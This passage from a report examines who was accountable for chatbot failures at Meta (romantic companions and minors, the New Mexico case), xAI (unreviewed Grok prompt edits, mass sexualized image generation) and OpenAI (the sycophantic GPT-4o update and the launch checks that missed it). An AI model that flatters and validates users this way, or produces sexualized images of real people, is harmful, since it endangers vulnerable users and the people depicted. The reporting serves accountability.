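More evidence about who decided what came from a lawsuit that was not originally about chatbots. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over the dangers that Facebook and Instagram posed to children. By August 2025, the parties to similar cases in California had finished discovery, the stage when each side must hand over documents, but New Mexico was still collecting them, according to Axios' *New Mexico emerges as a hub for kids' online safety* (2025). Torrez asked for records about chatbots, and Meta objected that this was "entirely infeasible" so close to trial. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that Torrez won the dispute on November 7. If discovery had already ended in New Mexico, the public might never have seen this evidence.

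In January 2026 a court filing made some of Meta's internal emails and messages public. Reuters described them in a story that DZRH News republished as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Most date from early 2024, when Meta was releasing chatbots designed as companions.

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic companions portrayed as under 18. Sinha did not believe that making and marketing such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors".

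In February an employee, whose name is redacted in the filing, said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thought companions should not have "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and that adults should not be able to have romantic interactions with underage characters. But according to a summary of a February 20 meeting, he also wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to present its approach in terms of "general principles of choice and non-censorship". He wanted to let adults have "racier" conversations about subjects like sex.

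In March one employee wrote to another that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but that "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision". The same exchange mentions work on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use.

Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, thought the company's approach to sexualized companions was unwise. He worried that teenagers might use them mainly for sexual interactions, and asked whether Meta really wanted its products "to be known for" this.

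It is easy to run these disputes together, but they concern different questions, and Zuckerberg did not always disagree with the safety staff.

| Question | Position of safety or policy staff | Zuckerberg's position, as others reported it |
|---|---|---|
| May adults create romantic characters under 18? | No | No |
| May minors have sexual conversations with chatbots? | Clegg was worried about them | Not "explicit" ones, at least for younger teens |
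| How restrictive should the rules be overall? | More restrictive | "Less restrictive than proposed" |
| Should parents be able to turn the chatbots off? | Yes | No |

Based on the messages, New Mexico alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to set reasonable limits. Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents" to give an inaccurate impression. He said even those documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create underage romantic chatbots.

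Stone's description of those two directions is accurate, but it doesn't answer the complaint about parental controls. Nor does it explain why the limit covered "explicit" conversations, or why "younger" teenagers were the only ones it definitely applied to. A chatbot can be romantic with a 14-year-old without being explicit, and a 17-year-old is still a minor. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters, saying it would restore access once it had a new version with parental controls.

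The messages are imperfect evidence. New Mexico chose them to help win a lawsuit, and Zuckerberg wrote none of those it cited. The phrase "Mark decision" comes from an employee who disagreed with the result and was relaying what GenAI leadership had said. Managers who want to end an argument have a reason to say that the chief executive has already settled it. The meeting summary is better evidence because it records specific views on a specific date, but it is also in someone else's words.

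### Diffuse approval or a decision from the top?

One reading of the case is that nobody decided that Meta's chatbots should romance children. A drafter wrote some bad examples, the lawyers checked for legal trouble, the policy staff checked for political trouble, and each assumed the chief ethicist or someone else was checking the rest. This reading fits the length of the document and Meta's insistence that senior people never meant to authorize the passages.

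The messages fit less well with the idea that reviewers overlooked romance between chatbots and minors in a long document. The people in charge of child safety had been arguing about related products, in writing, 19 months before the Reuters report, and the head of global policy thought Meta's approach was unwise. If the public policy staff who approved the standards worked for him, his own department may have approved rules that embodied an approach he disliked, and its name on the list of approvers would not show the disagreement.

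The other reading is that Zuckerberg had decided that the chatbots should be permissive, and the departments just approved his decision. Someone reading the standards would then have seen several departments in agreement, with no sign that Zuckerberg had made the decision or that anyone had opposed it. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Zuckerberg wanted looser limits on the chatbots, though a spokesperson denied that Meta had overlooked protections for children and teenagers.

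But this reading also has a large gap, because none of the messages Reuters quoted mentions the Content Risk Standards. They are about which products to build, how restrictive to be and whether to offer parental controls. Nobody has produced evidence that Zuckerberg saw the example about the eight-year-old, let alone approved it, and a chief executive would be unlikely to read a 200-page manual for raters.

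A combination of the two readings seems more plausible than either alone. Zuckerberg's reported wishes and the standards both rule out the most sexual material for younger users and leave room for romance short of that. The drafters may have been turning a general wish to be "less restrictive" into examples, and the approvers may then have checked the examples against that wish without asking whether it was sensible. If so, Zuckerberg is responsible for the direction, and the drafters and approvers are responsible for applying it to a child of eight. This is a guess, and it would be wrong if the drafters wrote the passages before February 2024 or never heard what Zuckerberg wanted.

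Taken together, Meta's two defenses also reflect badly on the company. In August 2025 Stone said the passages were an error, and in January 2026 he said Zuckerberg had personally given directions about romance and minors. If the passages violated those directions, several departments approved something the chief executive had forbidden, and apparently nobody noticed. If they did not, the directions were too weak to protect children from what Meta now says it should never have allowed.

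To choose between these accounts, an investigator would need the dated versions of the document, the reviewers' comments on each, and some record of what the drafters were told to do. Two senators asked for much of this.

### What Hawley and Markey asked for

The day after the Reuters report, Senator Josh Hawley (2025), chair of a subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, wrote to Zuckerberg to announce an investigation. He intended to learn "who approved these policies" and how long they had been in effect. He asked for every draft, redline (a copy showing the edits) and final version of the standards. He also requested the guidelines for evaluators, a list of the products the standards governed, and anything Meta's staff had prepared for senior leaders about the risks. He told the company to preserve its emails, chat messages and other records.

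Drafts and redlines are worth requesting because they could show when somebody added the passages on children and whether any reviewer tried to remove them. But Hawley's most specific request about individuals is narrower than his stated aim. He asked for documents showing the "decision trail" for *removing or revising* parts of the standards, including who decided, when, why and who was notified. His numbered requests include no equivalent item for the original approval. If Meta read the letter narrowly, it could explain in detail who deleted the passages in August 2025 and leave investigators to work out from the drafts who had approved them.

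Senator Edward Markey (2025) wrote to Meta on September 8, repeating his 2023 request that it not let minors use its chatbots. He also asked for a copy of the standards and an explanation of how Meta had "produced, approved, and used" them. He asked how people add examples to the document and who approves them, which bears directly on the claim of error. Either somebody approved the example about the eight-year-old, or examples needed no approval and the departments' agreement covered much less than it appeared to.

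Markey also asked whether red teamers, who deliberately attack a system to find its faults, used the standards or could see them. Testers who rely on the same rulebook as the raters will tend to repeat its mistakes. A tester who looked up romantic conversation with a child would have found it listed as acceptable and might have recorded a pass.

Hawley gave Meta until September 19 to respond, and Markey gave it until September 29. The day before Hawley's deadline, his office announced in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) that it was extending the investigation to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap, with a new deadline of October 17 for all five companies. The office also said Zuckerberg had turned down an opportunity to testify. The announcement came too early to show what documents Meta handed over or whether the senators ever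 got the record of decisions they wanted.

The public learned about the "Mark decision" from New Mexico's lawsuit, probably because a judge could order Meta to hand over its records. A senator's letter can't compel a company to do that, so the company risks little by answering vaguely.

### How far the courts dealt with chatbots

On March 24, 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law, 75,000 times. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million. Meta said it disagreed and would appeal, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law*.

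The verdict was about social media. The state had accused Meta of making false public statements about the safety of its platforms while knowing that they facilitated child sexual exploitation, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Attorney General Raúl Torrez on What's Next in New Mexico's Case*. Investigators created a profile of a 13-year-old girl, and adults soon sent it many messages and solicitations. The jury also saw internal documents about how encrypting Facebook Messenger would affect Meta's ability to report child abuse, according to Gioino (2026) in *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico*. The state sued before Meta released its AI companions. Chatbot records later became part of the case, but neither Hendrix nor Gioino reports that the jury made any finding about chatbots or about who had approved their rules.

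The second phase of the case, which Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided without a jury, dealt directly with chatbots. On August 6 he ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance in New Mexico and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to reduce the harm. He also imposed two rules for chatbots, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026). Meta must prohibit users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots, and adults from getting the chatbots to simulate such interactions with a minor. Meta's staff had been arguing about both subjects in early 2024.

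Biedscheid noted that Meta had spent much of the case explaining that teenagers get around its safety tools, and then "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using its chatbots as intended. The same criticism would apply to an approval chain that considers only how a product is supposed to be used.

The judge's order has limited reach within Meta. Its chatbot rules protect only children in New Mexico, as Education Week (2026) points out. They last five years, though that period can be paused during an appeal. Meta must send the court a status report twice a year, but the judge refused to appoint the child safety monitor the state had requested. Under the state's proposal, the monitor could have investigated Meta's internal systems and received confidential reports from employees, and so might have been able to find out who approves chatbot rules and who objects.

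The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) also names Meta Platforms, Inc. as the only defendant. The judgment imposes consequences on the company, as the state asked, and leaves Meta to decide whether any drafter, approver or executive should also face consequences.

On August 26, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, while Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). About $5 billion of the larger sum depends on whether Meta's rivals adopt comparable limits. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Hendrix's *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (2026). The settlement still needed court approval when the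 parties announced it.

In this lawsuit, also about Facebook and Instagram, the states had accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks, according to the California Attorney General's Office. The settlement's main terms are a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers, a block at night, silent notifications during school, hidden like counts and better age checks. Torrez, whose state was not part of the deal, told Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, that he had hoped it would include New Mexico's "direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors". He has an interest in making his own result look stronger, but he also called the settlement "real progress".

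The settlement ended the states' trial eight days after it began, before a jury could reach a verdict. An independent auditor will check for five years whether Meta complies with the terms. These checks can help show whether the time limits work, but they give the auditor no obvious reason to ask who approved a chatbot rulebook. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, said after a first look at the settlement that he could see no monitoring of Meta's internal data. Torrez had already begun drafting a state law to extend child safety protections to AI chatbots.

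## Grok: blamed employees, unclear owners and two companies

Twice in early 2025, someone added political instructions to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. Both times, xAI blamed an employee. Nobody seemed to have approved these changes, whereas several departments at Meta had approved the rules that the company later disowned.

Grok has its own app and also replies publicly to posts on X, formerly Twitter. Musk bought X in 2022, and by May 2025 xAI owned it.

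### Three incidents, three explanations

In early 2025, Grok named Musk and Donald Trump among the leading sources of misinformation on X. In February, a change to its system prompt shielded both men from the accusation. xAI attributed the change to a former OpenAI employee, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin wrote that this person "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and had not asked anyone to confirm the edit, Newsday reported.

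On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Musk has often promoted the claim that white South Africans are under attack, and the country's government strongly denies that there is a genocide. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. A chatbot's answers normally vary, but Grok made nearly identical points whatever the question. Golbeck concluded that somebody had written the response into Grok's instructions and made a mistake that caused it to come up far more often than intended.

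xAI explained itself nearly two days later, in a statement that VentureBeat printed in full. At about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". This violated xAI's policies and "core values", and whoever did it had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes.

In July, Grok produced antisemitic posts that drew on neo-Nazi tropes and called itself "MechaHitler", as Branch (2026) recounts in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*. xAI apologized, and this time it blamed an update to the software around the model rather than an employee. It said the update had brought back outdated instructions, which left Grok prone to echoing extremist posts by X users for 16 hours.

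### What change control would have recorded

Software companies' standard defense against unapproved edits is change control. An engineer who wants to alter a live system submits the exact edit and the reason for it, a second person approves the edit, and the system rejects any edit without approval. The process leaves a record for anyone investigating a failure, and it works well for short texts such as system prompts.

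xAI's statement about May contains only part of what such a record would hold:

| What a change record holds | What xAI disclosed about May 14 |
|---|---|
| Time of the change | About 3:15 a.m. Pacific time |
| Exact words added or removed | Only that they called for a set response on a political topic |
| Author | Not named |
| Reviewer | None, because the author circumvented review |
| Reason for the change | Not given |
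| How the edit went live without approval | Not given |

Since xAI knew the time of the change so precisely, it probably had a log. Such logs usually record which account made each change, so the company could probably have quickly identified the account's owner.

xAI also promised new checks to "ensure that xAI employees can't modify the prompt without review", which implies that until then they could. Review was apparently a rule that employees were expected to follow, and the software did not enforce it. The company had reason to know this was a weakness, because by Babuschkin's account an employee had changed the prompt in February without asking anyone. Somebody at xAI could have closed the gap in the three months before May. That person, or whoever failed to give anyone the job, also bears some responsibility for what happened, but xAI's explanation covers only the person who made the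 edit.

Change control would probably have helped less in July. xAI did not say that anyone had bypassed review that time. If a reviewer approved the update, the review took place and failed, perhaps because the reviewer read the code but never saw the old instructions it would bring back.

A change record also may not show who wanted the change. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, said he often showed her messages telling xAI engineers to make Grok "more 'based'", slang for blunt and unconcerned with political correctness. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported her account in The Washington Post article *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. St. Clair is not a neutral witness, because she is in a custody dispute with Musk and Grok users had made degrading images of her. But if a chief executive does ask for changes by message, the record will list the engineer as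 the author unless the engineer notes who asked for the change.

### Did xAI keep its promises?

After the May incident, xAI also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could comment on every change. It said it would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and catch what automated systems missed.

xAI published prompts almost at once, and Newsday was quoting from them within a day. In July, outsiders could see from the prompts that xAI had recently added a line telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and that xAI deleted the line as the antisemitic posts spread.

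However, the published set may have been incomplete. A few weeks after Musk returned to xAI full-time in 2025, the company released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained Ani's instructions from the source code of Grok's website. They told Ani to expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" from the user and to be jealous and possessive. Another companion's instructions called for a connection that would leave users "wanting more right now". These lines would have interested the public at least as much as the ones about politics, and reporters should not have had to get them from source code.

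Outsiders can't easily check whether xAI has kept its promise of mandatory review. xAI did not blame another rogue edit in July. That could mean the new checks were working, but it could also mean a reviewer had approved a bad change.

The promise of monitoring looks weakest. In July, by xAI's own account, the faulty update stayed live for 16 hours. In June, users complained that Grok would edit photos of real women to undress them, and one post about it got more than 27 million views. A team watching for bad answers could hardly have missed it, yet Grok was still doing this six months later, on a far larger scale. Perhaps the monitors did not consider this an incident, or they reported it but had no power to stop it.

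### What a public prompt can and cannot show

A published prompt lets outsiders read a company's standing instructions and see when they change. If the company has told its chatbot to protect the owner's reputation and publishes the real prompt, people will find out. This probably deters employees from adding some bad instructions, since they know strangers will read them.

Predicting a model's behavior from its prompt is much harder. The Decoder reports that on May 15 Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, suggesting that somebody might have manipulated it for political reasons. The Decoder thought this might be a side effect of the unauthorized edit. But according to Newsday, xAI had fixed the prompt the day before, and the version it published on May 15 told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media".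 The approved instructions may therefore have contributed as much as the unapproved ones. Someone reading that line in advance could easily have thought it harmless, or even sensible.

Nor can anyone learn from a prompt how the model was trained. Tests in April 2025 found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that the company had retrained the model or adjusted its outputs in some other way. There are more innocent explanations, such as a change in the posts Grok was drawing on, and nobody could tell which explanation was right by reading the prompt. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more transparency about controls other than the prompt.

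Readers also cannot confirm that the file on GitHub is what the model receives. If xAI's explanation of the July posts is right, software added instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use, and anyone who relied on the official text would not have seen them. An outsider would need a log of the full text that reached the model to check.

### Can an unnamed employee be accountable?

xAI did not name the employee responsible for the May edit. Under Bovens's definition, the employee could still have been accountable to a manager who demanded an explanation and could impose a penalty. Nobody outside xAI knows whether this happened. The public got a statement, but neither xAI nor X answered Newsday's emailed questions, so the company had explained itself without letting anyone question the explanation.

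There are decent reasons to withhold the employee's name. The subject was inflammatory, and strangers might have threatened the person. A name would also have given people someone to blame without telling them whether the employee was acting on a request. xAI could have disclosed more useful facts without identifying anyone: how senior the employee was, whether anyone had asked for the edit, what it contained, what happened to its author, and who had left the prompt open to unreviewed changes.

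Many people wondered whether Musk was behind the edit, since Grok was repeating a favorite theme of his, but there is no public evidence that he was. When a Rolling Stone writer asked Grok about it, Grok generated a reply that this was unlikely because Musk would not need to "sneak around like some intern". Grok also generated a reply that attributed the edit to "some rogue employee". Neither reply is evidence, because there is no reason to think that Grok could see xAI's records. The word "unauthorized" is also hard to apply here, because an employee who writes what the owner would like to hear may assume that he would approve.

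The February explanation was worse in some ways. xAI did not name that employee either, but it gave enough detail for colleagues to guess who it was, and it invited the public to blame OpenAI's culture for a change that protected xAI's owner. If a new engineer had not absorbed xAI's culture, the people who hired the engineer and gave them access to the prompt were partly at fault.

### The sexualized images

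xAI could point to one edit or update in each of these incidents, but not for the images that Grok produced the following winter. In December 2025 xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, and anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photo of a real person. Users had Grok put women into tiny bikinis and sexual poses without their consent, and some did the same with pictures of children. The images spread quickly on X.

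The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The center used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced on X in those 11 days, then extrapolated from the results.

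The figure for children therefore rests on only about 100 images in the sample, and chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. Misjudging the ages of people in generated images could add a larger error. The center also counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualized, and nobody can tell from a picture whether the person consented, so Branch goes beyond the evidence in calling all 3 million images nonconsensual. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, also treats an estimate as a minimum by writing that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But even if the true number were half the estimate, Grok would have produced a sexualized image of a child about every 80 seconds.

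### What xAI told its raters

Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some anonymously, and obtained internal documents. Their account suggests that xAI had been changing its approach to sexual material for months before the scandal. Musk and xAI did not respond to a detailed request for comment.

xAI had originally told people on several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's outputs, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. In spring 2025, the company sent a waiver to its human data team, which oversees hundreds of "AI tutors", xAI's name for raters. It asked team members to agree to work with "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content" and warned that this might traumatize them. Human resources also told the team to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material.

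By summer the labeling instructions had also changed. A worker on the image generator heard that they could now label AI-generated nudes. This worker had often seen requests to undress someone since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. An employee on the audio team said they regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations, and sometimes on depictions of sexual violence.

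A company could use labeled sexual images to teach a model either to make such images or to refuse to. But a manager on the human data team said that explicit material came up while the team was training Grok to take part in sexual conversations. If the 90% estimate is even roughly right, any efforts xAI made to teach Grok to refuse were not working.

Whoever wrote the waiver had considered how the material might harm the people who labeled it and had asked for their agreement, but no one asked the women in the photos for theirs. A conscientious rater could sign the waiver, follow every instruction, including the new labeling rules, and still help produce the scandal.

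Siddiqui and colleagues do not identify who changed the labeling rules. They report that Musk was pressing hard to make Grok more popular, and that in meeting after meeting he promoted a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent conversing with it. Grok's popularity rose during the scandal, with average daily downloads of its app 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December. It is fair to hold Musk responsible for a goal that gave his staff a reason to favor sexual material, but it would take more evidence to show that he approved the undressing of real people.

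### Warnings with nowhere to go

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Its job was to prevent major harms, such as people using Grok to build cyberweapons, so it may not have been responsible for photos edited to undress people. A small group of senior leaders in charge of product safety, AI safety and model behavior held much of the remaining responsibility. Three of them announced in early December that they were leaving, the same month xAI added its editing tools to X. The reporters do not establish why they left, but it was a bad time for xAI to lose people who could have delayed a launch.

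Members of X's own safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and in writing, that the tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two people. They also knew that X's main way of finding child abuse material would fail. It compared uploads with a database of known illegal images, and a picture that Grok has just created matches nothing in the database.

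But X's safety staff, who had noticed the fault and were willing to object to it, found it hard to work out which team at xAI to contact to get it fixed. This is a more basic failure than the ones at NASA or, as far as anyone knows, at Meta. Brown's advice that AI suppliers give their customers a way to report problems would have applied here, even though xAI owned X.

### Blaming the users

In early January, X's safety account said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

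In July 2026, xAI sued a 67-year-old Grok user in Texas. The company accuses him of using Grok to sexualize images of adults and children, as 24matins reported in *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026). xAI also says he got around Grok's safeguards, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026).

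Siddiqui and colleagues quote Musk as saying he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He said Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal because its operating principle was to obey the law of each country or state. He also said that if "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" sometimes led to something unexpected, xAI fixed the bug immediately.

The denial is narrow, because most of the public complaints concerned people in bikinis, underwear or sexual poses, and an image can sexualize a child without showing the child naked. His remark about hacking is also hard to reconcile with how easy the images were to get. The worker who saw Grok comply with about 90% of requests was describing plain requests to undress someone. Reuters found that Grok would still produce sexualized images after users openly stated that the subject had not consented, according to The News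 International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

The people who asked for these images are also to blame, and some of them committed crimes. Their guilt doesn't reduce xAI's responsibility for giving the tool to everyone with an account. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where an operator takes the blame for a machine, and xAI seems to want its customers to take the blame for Grok.

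X's later restrictions show how much the company could control. It first limited image generation on X to paying accounts. Critics said this merely charged people for the abuse. X then said it would block images of real people in revealing clothing in places where such images were illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. The Post found that users in the United States could still make these images in the app.

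### Two companies and one chatbot

It is hard to say which company was responsible, because regulators enforce laws against particular legal entities for particular services, and Grok involves two companies. xAI builds the model, while X runs the network on which the Grok account posts its images. The two were legally distinct even though xAI already owned X when the scandal broke. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026.

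In Britain, this means the law treats an image differently depending on which service somebody used to make it. Under the Online Safety Act, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can act against X over illegal images that users share there (Ofcom, 2026). If somebody makes the same image in the standalone Grok app, Ofcom generally cannot act on its creation unless other users of the app can see it, the chatbot searched the internet to make it, or it is pornographic. Even for pornography, the Act only requires age checks. Ofcom therefore opened a case against X in January but said in February that it could not investigate xAI over illegal images from the standalone service.

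The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms such as X to assess and reduce the risks of their services. X has published three annual reports under this law, and none of them mentions or assesses Grok, according to Vergnolle. X does discuss child sexual abuse material in the reports. It calls this a "highly adversarial area" but concludes that it is managing the problem, and rates the material's spread on the platform as a "low risk item".

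Whether X broke the law depends partly on whether Grok belonged in those reports. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok, found that Grok comes in three variants, and argues that it is either part of X's own service or a closely related system. In either case, X should have assessed it. This is one scholar's reading, and the European Commission has not yet ruled on it. The opposite reading is unattractive, though, because it would let a platform leave its riskiest feature out of its reports by having a sister company build it.

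An internal risk report is also one of the few documents that would have required someone to record who was responsible for Grok's behavior on X. To assess the editing tools, X would have had to ask xAI who was testing them and who could turn them off. X's safety staff later needed this information and could not find it.

### Where the investigations stand

Ofcom's case remains open. According to Digital Policy Alert, the regulator announced in February that it would audit Grok's behavior on X, using accounts and devices it controlled. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It stopped pursuing X's duties to protect children from pornography, without making findings on those duties, after it found a flaw in the age checks and X fixed it. As of the October update to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited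 Company* (2026), Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, the step at which it would tell X what it had done wrong, but it aimed to publish more before the end of the year. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, is investigating both X and xAI over their use of personal data, including how they developed and deployed Grok.

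The European Commission opened its case on January 26. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is asking whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether X sent regulators a special report on Grok before deploying features that would greatly change the platform's risks. If X wrote the report, it should show what the company knew in advance and when. The investigation was still pending on December 3, when Vergnolle published her analysis.

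Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, becoming the first US states to take SpaceX to court over Grok's images (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). They argue that Musk's companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia also says that X misled millions of its residents by assuring them that their data and images would be safe (Virginia Attorney General's Office, *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*). The states are suing the parent company as well as X Corp., so they may not have to prove which part of Musk's business made each decision.

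The states also quote safety instructions for Grok, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Wired report. The instructions said to presume good faith, and that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily imply a minor. If the quotations are accurate, somebody wrote them and, if xAI kept its promise about mandatory review, somebody else approved them. The lawsuits could force the company to disclose who. SpaceX replied that users who made prohibited images had deliberately broken its terms of service and worked aggressively to bypass its safeguards, according to Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026).

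California's attorney general has also opened an investigation. But Branch, who works for the advocacy group Public Citizen, complained in February that federal agencies were still adopting Grok, including at a laboratory that handles nuclear weapons safety, without visibly reassessing it after the scandal.

French prosecutors have shown the most interest in individuals. They searched X's Paris offices in February and summoned Musk for questioning on April 20, but he did not appear. On May 7 the Paris prosecutor put investigating judges in charge of the case, as Reuters reported in *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The prosecutor asked them to place X Corp., xAI and its holding company under formal investigation, along with Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive. If they ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has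 the same effect as placing them under formal investigation.

The French case began with allegations about X's algorithms and later grew to include Grok's creation of sexual deepfakes and suspected complicity in distributing child pornography. A request to investigate Yaccarino therefore doesn't necessarily connect her to the images. Musk called the original investigation "politically motivated". *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reports that in late August Brousse, who leads the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime section, was calling in a forthcoming book for Musk to be formally investigated. The prosecutor's May request names nobody below chief executive, so it does not cover whoever rewrote the labeling rules.

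## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people so heavily that the company had to restore the old version within days. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and the new version had passed through the company's usual checks. This case differs from xAI's, where, by the company's account, an employee got around the review, and from Meta's, where several departments approved a bad rule.

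OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), describes how the company tests an update and decides to release it.

### Five days in April

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff watched usage figures and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time.

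OpenAI found that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people with mental health problems and people emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

### How several good changes made a bad model

Engineers trained GPT-4o on a mix of reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, whether it followed the Model Spec and whether users liked it.

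OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one new model. The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users, and fresher data. One was the reward signal based on thumbs-up clicks. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

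An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest verdict on the novelist's chapter 8 points and a flattering verdict 6, while users' clicks give the honest verdict 5 and the flattering one 9. If clicks count for 20% of the total, the honest verdict scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. Two teams each propose raising the weight of clicks by ten percentage points. Either change alone leaves the honest verdict ahead, 7.1 to 6.9, so both teams can truthfully report that their change did no harm. With both changes, clicks count for 40% and the flattering verdict scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8.

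If something like this happened, both changes helped cause the fault, so it is pointless to ask which team broke the model. Neither team could have found the fault by testing its own work. Only someone examining the combined model could have caught it, so the final checks mattered a great deal.

### What the launch checks found

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | "Generally looked good" |
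| Spot checks by expert testers | How the model felt to use, and whether it fitted the values in the Model Spec | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| A/B test, which gives the new model to a small group of users | Clicks, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like it |
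| Sycophancy evaluation | Not part of the launch process | None |

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested whether malicious users could do harm with the model. They were not designed to detect whether the model harmed well-meaning users by agreeing with them. OpenAI was also developing tests for faults such as deception, but used them more to track progress than to block releases.

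The A/B test had a worse flaw because one of its measures was thumbs-up clicks, which engineers had just trained the model partly to earn. A model that had learned to please people would naturally do well. As in NASA's reviews, a second check of the same evidence was treated as independent.

Expert testing was the only check that picked up even a faint sign of the problem. The testers were experienced designers who knew the Model Spec well and spent a lot of time talking to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style, which in hindsight may have been the same problem.

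### Was it unreasonable to launch?

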